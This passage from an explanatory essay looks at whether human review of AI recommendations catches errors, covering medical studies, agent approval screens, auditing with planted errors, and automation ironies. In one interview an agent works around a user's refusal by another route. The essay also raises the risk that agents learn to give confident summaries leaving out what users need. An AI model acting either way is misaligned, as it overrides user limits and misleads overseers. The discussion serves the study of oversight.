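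Their counts suggest instead that the doctors in the bleeding study deferred to the AI too little. Their first answer differed from the AI's in 1,510 cases, and they kept their own answer in 70 per cent of them. They corrected the AI often enough, standing by their answer in 410 of the 485 cases in which they were right and it was wrong. The damage came from the other 1,025 cases, in which the AI was right and they were wrong, because they kept their wrong answer in 649 of those. In the study of bowel growths, doctors kept their own answer in only 47 per cent of disagreements, and they were right in 79 per cent of those cases.

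The trap is therefore partly arithmetic. A more accurate machine is right in most of its disagreements with a person. If the person keeps their own answer equally often whether it is right or wrong, wrong overrides will outnumber right ones. As the machine improves, the person has to override it more selectively to avoid making the result worse. In the bleeding study, catching 410 errors would have made the doctors more accurate than the machine alone only if they had kept fewer than 410, or 40 per cent, of their 1,025 wrong answers. They kept 63 per cent. The same arithmetic may also be why the 2024 meta-analysis found losses where the AI was stronger.

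Seven studies is a small sample, and all four failures involved a simulated AI. The bleeding study used only 30 videos, so many of its 649 wrong overrides must have come from different doctors misjudging the same video. In another of the four failures, on inflamed areas of the small bowel, doctors made 336 right and 350 wrong overrides, and the team scored 80.3 per cent against the AI's 80.8 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. The largest success, a gain of nine points over the doctors alone in detecting spinal fractures, came from only 12 X-rays.

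A hospital can keep the same count in its ordinary work if doctors record a diagnosis before they see the AI's and the hospital later learns the truth. It should wait for enough overrides before drawing conclusions. Twelve right overrides and eight wrong ones are too few to show that overriding helps, since 20 coin tosses give a split at least that uneven about half the time. A split of 120 to 80 would be unlikely to happen by chance.

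The rule also treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they seldom are. If missing a tumour does ten times as much harm as ordering a needless test, an override that catches a tumour outweighs nine that lead to needless tests. The hospital should then compare the harm its overrides prevent with the harm they cause, instead of just counting overrides.

### Combining judgments by statistics

An organisation can use a formula to combine a person's and a machine's judgments instead of giving the person the final decision. Suppose half of a clinic's X-rays show a fracture. A program that is right 80 per cent of the time reports a fracture, which makes the odds of a fracture 4 to 1. A doctor who is right 70 per cent of the time sees none, which on its own makes the odds 7 to 3 against. If their mistakes are unrelated, the formula multiplies the odds for a fracture, 4/1 × 3/7, and gives 12 to 7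 in favour, which agrees with the program's answer.

If the formula uses only these two accuracy figures, it will pick the program's answer in every disagreement, so it can never beat the program. It also needs information about when the doctor is more reliable than usual. Suppose she says she is certain, and her certain answers are right 90 per cent of the time. Her answer alone then gives odds of 9 to 1 against a fracture. Combined with the program's answer, the odds are 9 to 4 against, so the formula picks hers.

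*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) tested a more elaborate version. In the study, 145 people and several image-recognition programs sorted 4,800 distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as bears, boats and ovens. Each person also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. On the most distorted pictures, pairs of one person and one program were right 63.6 per cent of the time when the formula used only their answers, and 74.8 per cent when it also used the confidence of both and the kinds of mistakes each tended to make.

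A person paired with a program often did better than two people or two programs, because people and programs made mistakes on different pictures. A person's judgments correlated with a program's at about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people or two programs. A program less accurate than people could therefore be a more useful second opinion than another person, and adding a person could improve on the judgments of a more accurate program.

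This worked only when the person and the program were about equally accurate. A large enough gap in accuracy would have cancelled the benefit even if their judgments had been completely unrelated. Steyvers and colleagues compared mixed pairs with pairs of two people or two programs, so their result bears on whether to get a second opinion from a person or a program. An organisation that wants to know whether it needs a person at all must still compare the mixed pair with the machine alone.

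### Why a better AI did not help radiologists

Multiplying the odds, as the formula does, is valid only if the two judgments rest on separate evidence. Radiologists seem to do something similar even when the evidence is the same. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists diagnose chest X-rays under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with an AI's estimated probabilities of disease added, with the patient's clinical history added, or with both added.

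The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not improve their diagnoses on average. Seeing the clinical history did improve them. The radiologists took the AI into account, since their own estimates moved towards its estimates. This improved their diagnoses when the AI was highly confident and made them worse when it was unsure.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight, and they treated it as independent of what they had already seen. Giving it too little weight cannot by itself make the AI's help harmful, because moving even slightly towards good information is an improvement. But the help can become harmful when radiologists treat shared evidence as independent, because they then count it twice.

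Suppose a patient has a 50 per cent chance of having pneumonia before anyone looks at the X-ray. A faint shadow on the image doubles the odds to 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. The AI's estimate, based on the same shadow, is also 67 per cent. It adds no new evidence, so the probability should stay at 67 per cent. A radiologist who treats the estimate as fresh evidence doubles the odds again, to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. If she diagnoses pneumonia whenever the probability is above 75 per cent, she will make a diagnosis that neither she nor the AI would have made alone.

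Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should handle each case, including the cost of radiologists' time. They found that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's estimate. If radiologists combined the information correctly, many more cases would be worth giving to a radiologist with the AI. This supports delegated decisions over integrated ones, at least until training can correct radiologists' mistakes in combining the information.

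Accuracy in this study meant agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of the diseases have no definitive test. The AI lacked the clinical histories, which is one reason the radiologists could still contribute. They would lose some of that advantage if a hospital gave its AI the histories too.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) works out mathematically what double-counting implies as AI improves. The result depends on overlap, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. With little overlap, a person with AI does best at first, and the AI alone does best once it is strong enough. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes people's decisions worse, so they should work without it until it improves. With heavy overlap, a person with AI is never the best choice, so the organisation should switch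 straight from the person alone to the AI alone. The AI alone eventually does best in all three cases, but the model assumes that people never learn to use the AI's advice better.

Moehring therefore suggests in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* that a buyer might do well to choose a slightly less accurate AI that draws on different information. For example, a radiologist who has already studied an X-ray may gain more from a program that searches the patient's old records than from one that reads the same image more accurately.

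### The case for taking doctors out of the decision

Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and three co-authors argue in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (published in the medical journal JAMA, August 2026) that some patients might be better off without a doctor's judgment. They say AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at questioning patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines and managing chronic disease. They argue that once AI alone is "consistently superior" to doctors alone, it also does better than the two together, so doctors who are there to correct its errors will probably introduce more errors than they fix.

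For that last step they rely on the 2024 meta-analysis and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which doctors with AI did no better than AI alone, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). Their evidence that AI is better than doctors includes a comparison in which an OpenAI model put the correct diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases. Twenty internists did so in 15.9 per cent of the 302 cases they reviewed. In another comparison, the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, a restriction they would not face in a hospital. The authors acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. Two of them also have a financial interest: Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai Health and OpenAI.

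Some evidence does come from real patients. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), the physician Robert Wachter published a reply from Emanuel and Baker-Butler, who co-wrote the JAMA article he disagrees with. They cite a study of 461 visits in which an AI questioned each patient online and recommended treatment, and a physician with access to that recommendation also saw the patient. The physicians' own recommendations were worse than the AI's, a serious result for anyone who expects a doctor's review to improve the machine's advice. However, some physicians may have missed the advice rather than rejected it, because having access to it doesn't mean they read it.

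The argument holds only if "consistently superior" means that the AI is better on every kind of case anyone can identify. A doctor could then help only by noticing an unusual fact, such as Meehl's broken leg. If the AI is better only on average, the weaker party can still contribute by taking the cases it handles better. People did so in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, though hardly at all in Xu and colleagues' wider one.

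The 2024 meta-analysis does not rule this out. In more than 95 per cent of the arrangements it covered, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The analysis is therefore good evidence against letting people overrule a stronger machine whenever they like, but much weaker evidence against giving them only the cases they handle better.

Other experiments have also found complementarity. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answered more questions correctly than GPT-4o did alone. They improved even on questions GPT-4o could not solve alone, so copying its answers can't explain the whole gain. In a stock-ordering experiment reported in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who could revise a language model's orders scored about 10 per cent better than whichever did better alone, people or the model. The gain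 was too large to be explained by chance in who took part, but it came from only three patterns of demand.

The clinical successes challenge Emanuel and colleagues less than they seem to. In the studies of bowel growths and spinal fractures, the doctors were already more accurate than the AI, so the condition for leaving the doctors out did not hold. The AI for bowel growths comes from a study published in 2022, and a newer system might well be more accurate than the doctors.

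Wachter accepts that doctors may sometimes get in the way when an AI already has the relevant facts. But he objects that Emanuel and colleagues undervalue what doctors do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments, and that patients will go on wanting it. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, similarly asks whether anyone with chest pain would want an AI to treat them in the emergency room. Many people surely would not, and that is a reason to have a doctor at the bedside, who can examine the patient, explain the choices and find out what the patient wants. But this preference does not show that the doctor should be free to overrule the AI's diagnosis. A hospital should decide that by counting how often such overrides turn out to be right.

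## Making human review able to catch machine errors

A hospital that counts overrides learns how often its doctors were right when they disagreed with the machine, but not how carefully they checked its recommendations when they agreed. In the most common arrangement, the machine recommends and a person approves, and the records look the same whether that person thought for ten minutes or approved by reflex.

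An approval is more than a formality only if the reviewer would have rejected a wrong recommendation. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists four conditions for this, from a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen. The reviewer has to know the system, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it and be able in practice to intervene. These conditions are sensible, but an insurance adjuster could meet all four and still approve the wrongful denial of a claim, so an organisation also has to measure whether its reviewers catch errors.

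### Why people approve wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong. It can develop for understandable reasons. An adjuster who has checked 200 recommendations and found them all sound has good grounds to expect the next one to be sound too. Because checking takes effort and seldom finds an error, she checks less, and so she misses the bad recommendation when it comes.

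Anchoring is the tendency for the first answer a person sees to influence their later judgment. If the adjuster reads "refuse: damage predates the policy" before she opens the photographs, she will probably look for old damage in them. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that AI makes anchoring more likely than older instruments did because a laboratory analyser gives the doctor a figure to interpret, whereas an AI system supplies the interpretation.

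Approval fatigue comes from the number of requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's AI agent for programmers, says that after many clicks people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". This can happen even if every request is clear and reviewers have little trust in the machine.

Anchoring and fatigue need different remedies. Hiding the recommendation until the adjuster has recorded her own view prevents anchoring, but it doesn't reduce the fatigue of an adjuster with 400 claims left to review. Halving the number of claims she sees would relieve her fatigue, but the recommendation would still anchor her judgment.

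### Doctors given planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects people from automation bias. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

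Doctors with the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for those with the altered ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with the unaltered recommendations and 76.1 per cent with the altered ones. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of participants did so.

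These scores are averages over all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered the doctors' scores by about 23 points in the cases that contained them.

The trial can't show that doctors are especially credulous towards machines, because it had no group that received the same errors from a textbook or a consultant. Wrong information from any source could have had the same effect, since mislabelled blood tests and confident colleagues also mislead doctors. The trial also had no group that worked without advice, so it can't show that doctors did worse with bad advice than they would have with none. The term "automation bias" in the title therefore implies somewhat more than the trial established.

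However, why doctors trust wrong advice hardly matters to a hospital that relies on them to catch the AI's errors, since trained doctors often missed them. The objection matters more when the hospital is deciding whether to use the AI at all. If doctors trust wrong advice from colleagues just as readily, and colleagues are wrong more often than the AI, patients may be better off with the AI even though its errors get through.

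### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

The obvious remedy for anchoring is to make reviewers commit to a judgment before they see the machine's recommendation. This is one kind of cognitive forcing, which interrupts people before they can simply accept a recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three cognitive forcing designs with ordinary explanations in an experiment with 199 people. Cognitive forcing significantly reduced reliance on wrong advice, and on average it helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't.

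Forcing people to think before they accept a machine's advice has drawbacks. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes that it also made people rely less on correct advice. The paper treats forcing as a change in how much effort thinking takes. The side effect is therefore unsurprising, since people who have to work harder before accepting advice will accept less of it, good or bad. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. In an experiment cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 participants judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

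Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, varied when people saw an AI's suggestion. They asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles in photographs, and 153 primary care physicians to name skin diseases. Some participants answered first and then saw the AI's suggestion. Others saw the suggestion with the photograph, answered, and then reconsidered with the suggestion hidden. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy among either the public or the physicians.

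The order may still have affected who caught the AI's errors. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share who answered correctly only when the AI did was 19 percentage points higher when the AI went first. Among the public, it was about 8 points higher, which could be due to chance. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, written when Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026, concludes that doctors' ability to catch AI errors depends on thinking for themselves first. That is plausible, but the equal final accuracy weakens the evidence for it.

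A trial with 70 American clinicians found a small advantage for the opposite order. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, report average scores of 85 per cent when the AI gave its opinion first, 82 per cent when the clinician did, and 75 per cent without AI. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. The AI alone averaged 87 per cent, so clinicians who moved towards its answers usually improved. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's advice, so the trial measures how well clinicians use good advice in each order and provides little evidence about which order helps them catch bad advice.

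Everett and colleagues also found that the AI anchored on clinicians' diagnoses. When clinicians went first, the AI received their diagnoses along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore run the AI on the case alone and show the doctor its result only after the doctor has made a diagnosis.

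The most discouraging evidence comes from an experiment published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026. According to the summary in *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026), 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered in steps from 90 per cent to 60, 50 and zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 per cent to about 58 per cent. Only six of them volunteered that the AI had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

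Some of the physicians had to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer. This did not improve their performance. In the last block, where every AI answer was wrong, they scored 52 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. With so few participants, that gap is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but the result counts against treating it as a reliable way to catch AI errors.

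Anyone who followed the AI throughout the last block would have scored zero. The physicians must have rejected its answer more often than not, but they still missed about four errors in ten and mostly did not recognise that the machine had failed. The experiment tested a single skill in a laboratory, 38 per cent of the physicians were still in training, and few real systems fail so abruptly. A slower decline might be even harder for one reviewer to notice, which is a good reason to also monitor accuracy across all reviewers' cases.

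Recording a judgment before seeing the machine's answer can help only if the reviewer can judge reasonably well unaided. A radiologist who writes down a diagnosis first can compare it with the AI's answer. But someone who can barely tell two heart sounds apart has written down a guess, and may reasonably abandon it when the machine disagrees. Judging first also takes as long as deciding without the machine, so an organisation that adopted the machine to save time may have to limit this procedure to a sample of cases.

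### Explanations, confidence ratings and warnings

Developers often propose explanations as the remedy, on the theory that a reviewer who can see the machine's reasons will notice bad ones. The dermatology study tested four displays on members of the public. All four showed the AI's answer and confidence, and three added further information.

| What people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
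|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Highlighted areas of the photograph | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation from a language model | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written explanation was the most persuasive display whether or not the AI was right. Because the AI was right on ten of every twelve photographs, the written explanation also produced the largest average gain in accuracy, 7.7 points against 4.8 for the answer and confidence alone. If these effects stayed the same at other levels of AI accuracy, the written explanation would give the better average of the two whenever the AI was right more than about 58 per cent of the time. A company that compared only average accuracy would choose the display that made people worst at catching errors.

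Physicians were much harder to mislead, and wrong AI suggestions barely changed their accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, and the finding that medical students deferred more on the same task supports their explanation. But the task was so hard that the physicians' unaided first diagnosis was right only 11.5 per cent of the time, which left few correct answers for wrong advice to change. A test on cases that doctors normally get right would be much better evidence that they resist wrong advice.

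Whether an explanation helps a reviewer catch errors depends on what it contains. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. For example, an agent might recommend rejecting an invoice as a duplicate. If it shows the earlier payment with the same invoice number, the reviewer can check the claim in seconds. If it writes that the supplier's billing pattern is irregular, she has to study the whole account.

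The written explanations of moles were mostly of the second kind. In one case the AI called a harmless mole a melanoma and gave the explanation "The shape of one half does not match the other half". A member of the public could see some asymmetry in the picture but could not judge how much was normal. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment made the check itself easier by showing people quotations without the AI's verdict, which improved their answers.

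Confidence ratings can direct a reviewer's attention if they are lower on the cases the machine gets wrong. The dermatology study can't show whether the ratings helped, because everyone who saw the AI's answer also saw its confidence. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial of a rating from outside the system. The researchers gave 72 physicians trained in using AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and put deliberate errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also received a nudge, a prompt that steers attention without restricting choice. It gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and marked each recommendation with a traffic-light colour and a score, which was the average of scores from three language models from different families.

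Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher, though the data are compatible with anything from 1.4 to 13.9 points. This is the most encouraging result among these remedies, and the nudge requires little extra work from the reviewer. However, the traffic light both encouraged physicians to think and gave them the verdict of three other models on each recommendation. The trial didn't test these two parts separately or compare the physicians with the three models alone, so the improvement may have come mostly from the models' checks.

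The traffic light might also work less well on errors that ChatGPT makes on its own. The researchers wrote the planted errors themselves, so other models were unlikely to share them. But a model trained on text similar to ChatGPT's may make the same mistakes as ChatGPT and show a green light. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes that health systems audit how far their clinicians' errors overlap with the model's. A hospital should also check how far ChatGPT's naturally occurring errors overlap with those of the models behind the traffic light.

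### Approving what an agent does

A doctor reviewing a diagnosis has one answer to assess, but someone using an AI agent may have to approve hundreds of steps in a job that they themselves want finished. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this makes the user both client and overseer. A programmer may want the agent to repair a website by lunchtime, but as overseer she should stop it to read each command, which delays her own work.

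The agent also produces material faster than she can read it. It writes reasoning, revises its plan, chooses tools and passes results from one component to another. To judge a single request properly, she would need to know what the agent has already done and what comes next in its plan. Mitchell and colleagues describe programmers who cope by treating the plan as a reliable account of what the agent will do, or by assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

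Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission to act, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. Most requests were probably harmless, so approving 97 per cent may have been about right. To find out whether people were reading the requests, the company paid 1,053 testers to use the agent in a test environment and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command did not run it, because the researchers had changed only the text on the screen.

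The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. They caught about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, a drop consistent with approval fatigue. Anthropic's automated check, a program that reviews each action before it runs, stopped 937 of the same commands.

| Who stopped the dangerous command | Number of commands |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and the automated check | 137 |
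| Only the automated check | 800 |
| Only the tester | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

Adding the testers to the automated check would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, so they would have added almost no protection against requests of this kind.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish these figures, since it was replacing manual approval with the automated check as the default. The testers were also working on a project that wasn't theirs, so a deleted database wouldn't have affected them, and programmers may take more care with their own files. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. However, users had chosen their own setting, so the two groups may have differed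 in other ways. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

The same users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans but only 3 per cent of its requests for single permissions. They will have rejected some plans because they had changed their minds about what they wanted, so the 39 per cent figure doesn't measure errors caught. Still, the difference suggests that people examine a request more closely when they can understand it and care about the answer.

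Asking users to approve individual commands often fails to prevent errors. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those cases the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative; some cases involved both. The uninformative requests showed the command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows the agent to run whatever instructions the file contains.

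When a user denies an agent permission, it commonly looks for another way to do the task. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had refused several requests, but the agent continued with a different approach, and he or she couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. Trying another approach is helpful if the user objected only to the method, but it defeats the refusal if the user objected to the aim. An approval screen should let users specify which they object to.

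Experienced users seem to have moved away from approving each step. According to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), they turned on automatic approval more often than newcomers but also interrupted the agent more often. This may be a better use of their attention, provided they are watching when something goes wrong and notice it before the damage is done.

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both the software and the workplace. Several of them would reduce the number of decisions a person has to make:

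- Developers set out in advance what the agent may do without asking, and machines check whatever doesn't need human judgment.
- The agent finishes a sensible unit of work and presents all its changes together, so the user can see how they relate.
- Before a consequential step, the software requires explicit verification and may offer alternatives in place of a single recommendation to accept or refuse.
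- The screen asks a question at high-stakes moments, such as what assumption the approval depends on.
- Employers schedule breaks and rotate staff, and have someone other than the beneficiary of the work approve it.

The last proposal is the hardest to apply to a programmer working alone with an agent, but it most directly addresses the conflict between client and overseer. A company could leave ordinary changes to the programmer and require a colleague's approval before the agent touches customers' data. Reviewing work in units fits the evidence on plans, although a unit can also grow so large that nobody reads it. The paper is a position paper and doesn't test these measures in combination. The evidence on cognitive forcing suggests that people may click through an on-screen question without thinking about it.

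The paper also describes how careless approval could make later systems harder to review. Developers may train agents on users' approval. If tired users approve whatever comes with a short, confident summary, training will favour such summaries, even when they leave out what the user needed to know. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and have not measured it. Developers could guard against it by checking approvals against an independent test of the work's correctness before training on them.

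### What an auditor can check

An auditor can start by calculating how much time a reviewer has for each case. A reviewer who handles 600 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each, with no breaks. The auditor should then time an experienced colleague properly checking twenty of the same cases. If a proper check takes six minutes, one person can do 80 in a shift, and the other 520 are approved without one, whatever the reviewer's intentions. The organisation can hire more reviewers or have them check fewer cases, but it shouldn't report that a person reviews all 600.

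Time per case is also informative when it doesn't vary. A reviewer who spends 45 seconds on a one-page claim and 45 seconds on a forty-page file is probably not reading the file. But this check only works if the recorded time is time spent reading. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. As the reviewers gained experience, they wrote fewer comments, but the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The code probably spent most of the extra hours waiting in a queue.

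Planted errors are a much stronger test, because the auditor knows the right answer. The auditor takes real cases, alters the recommendations to resemble the machine's past mistakes, mixes a few into the normal work and withdraws them before they can take effect. If the machine gets 18 of a shift's 600 recommendations wrong and reviewers catch 20 per cent of the planted errors, about 14 real errors get through. Even a small test can reveal a serious problem. A reviewer who misses all 20 planted errors almost certainly catches fewer than one in seven.

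The auditor must also count the sound recommendations that reviewers reject. Otherwise, a reviewer who knows about the test can pass it by rejecting anything doubtful, which harms customers with good claims. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could use to rate staff. The monitoring will be more honest if the results are first used to fix the workload and the screen.

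Organisations often cite their override rate instead, because they already have it. A low rate proves nothing by itself, as these two reviewers show.

| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 600 | 600 |
| Wrong recommendations | 12 | 60 |
| Wrong recommendations refused | 12 | 6 |
| Sound recommendations refused | 0 | 6 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Errors that get through | 0 | 54 |

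The reason is that the override rate combines three quantities:

*override rate = (machine's error rate × share of errors caught) + (share of recommendations that are sound × share of those refused)*

An organisation that knows only how many machine decisions its reviewers overrode can't work out what share of the machine's errors they caught. A high override rate may mean that reviewers are vigilant, that the machine is poor, or that staff distrust it without cause.

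Trends in approval are just as ambiguous. Yu and colleagues' reviewers approved 27.9 per cent of the agents' submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 per cent in the last tenth, while their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Their approval rate for human programmers' code fell over the same months, so they had not become more lenient in general. The researchers think habituation under a growing workload is the most likely explanation, partly because the comments fell. But reviewers would also approve more and comment less if the agents' code had improved, and the researchers had no measure of its quality. Planting faulty submissions at the start and end of the period would have helped to show which explanation was right.

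A further check is how far the machine's advice moves people's answers. Cabitza and colleagues proposed ways to measure this influence, which they call technology dominance, in a paper listed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures. For a numerical judgment, a simple and widely used index is:

*weight given to advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (machine's answer − first answer)*

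Suppose a loan officer estimates a baker's chance of default at 6 per cent, sees the software's figure of 12 per cent and settles on 11 per cent. He has moved 5 of the 6 percentage points towards the software's figure, so the weight he gave it is 5 ÷ 6, or about 83 per cent. A weight of zero would mean that he ignored the software, and 100 per cent that he adopted its figure.

For yes-or-no decisions, the auditor can count how often people abandon their own answer when the machine is right and how often they do so when it is wrong. In the study of bleeding risk by Campagner and colleagues, doctors who disagreed with the AI gave way in 37 per cent of cases when it was right and 15 per cent when it was wrong, so they could evidently tell good advice from bad to some extent. Equal rates would have shown no such ability. A machine's strong influence on reviewers is therefore not a fault in itself,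 since they ought to give way often if it is usually right.

Calculating either measure requires a record of the reviewer's answer before they saw the machine's. This is the best reason to have reviewers judge first on at least a random sample of cases, even though the trials don't show that judging first reliably improves their decisions.

Finally, the auditor can examine the last twenty overrides to see how much extra work each required and what consequences the reviewer faced. Accepting the machine's recommendation may take one click, while rejecting it requires a written justification and a supervisor's signature. Rejecting it may also count against a target for cases closed. A reviewer who wrongly overrides the machine may have to explain the mistake, while one who wrongly agrees with it can point to the recommendation. Under such rules, a sensible employee with 48 seconds per case will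 accept the recommendation, and redesigning the screen is unlikely to change that. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rewarding good oversight and removing output targets that discourage scrutiny. A simple start is to require the same effort for either decision, for instance by asking for one line of reasons on a sample of cases, whether the reviewer accepts or rejects the recommendation.

If reviewers still miss most planted errors when they have enough time and lose nothing by refusing, the organisation should stop counting their approval as a safeguard. They may be more useful reviewing plans before the machine starts, or investigating a few cases in depth. An automated check may do better at the point of approval, as it did with the dangerous commands, but it also needs to be tested with planted errors.

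## Keeping people able to decide without the machine

Reviewers may also miss planted errors because they have forgotten how to do the task themselves, or never learned. More time and better incentives won't help them. An adjuster who has only ever assessed storm damage with software may have the authority to reject its recommendation, but she can't assess the damage herself. Her employer has the same problem if the supplier doubles the price or changes the model and nobody on the staff can settle claims without it. Dependence can then turn into subordination, because neither she nor her employer can realistically refuse the machine.

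### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how automation can produce this dependence. Her subject was industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft, and her main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers automate what they can, and leave people to watch the system and take over when it fails.
2. Taking over requires skill and knowledge that people acquire and keep only by using them.
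3. The operator of a reliable system seldom uses either.
4. When the system does fail, something unusual has probably gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual.
5. So the better the automation works, the less prepared the operator is for the job that remains.

An experienced operator changing a plant's output by hand reaches the new level smoothly in a few moves, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. After years of watching screens, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner again. Operators of manual plants also used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but operators responding to an alarm have no such time to prepare. Bainbridge added that the first automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

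Watching is a poor substitute for practice. People can't keep their attention on a screen where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour, however motivated they are. Operators may understand the problem better than their managers do. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch it to manual.

### Four minutes over the Atlantic

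Air France flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals probably blocked its airspeed probes. The autopilot disconnected while the captain was resting, and two co-pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude. The one at the controls pulled the nose up sharply. In less than a minute the aircraft was outside its safe flight limits, and it then stalled, meaning the wings no longer produced enough lift. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

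France's air accident investigators report in BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that neither co-pilot had received in-flight training in manual flying at high altitude or in handling unreliable airspeed readings there. They had practised approaching a stall at about 10,000 feet, knowing the warning was coming. They had no chance to learn on ordinary flights, because the autopilot flew the aircraft at cruising altitude.

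The investigators did not establish that the pilots had lost their skills, although people often cite the crash as an example of skill loss. On this evidence, the co-pilots had never acquired the skill they needed, as Bainbridge had predicted for later generations of operators. An internal Air France review found that some long-haul pilots flew poorly, but it didn't show whether they had once flown better.

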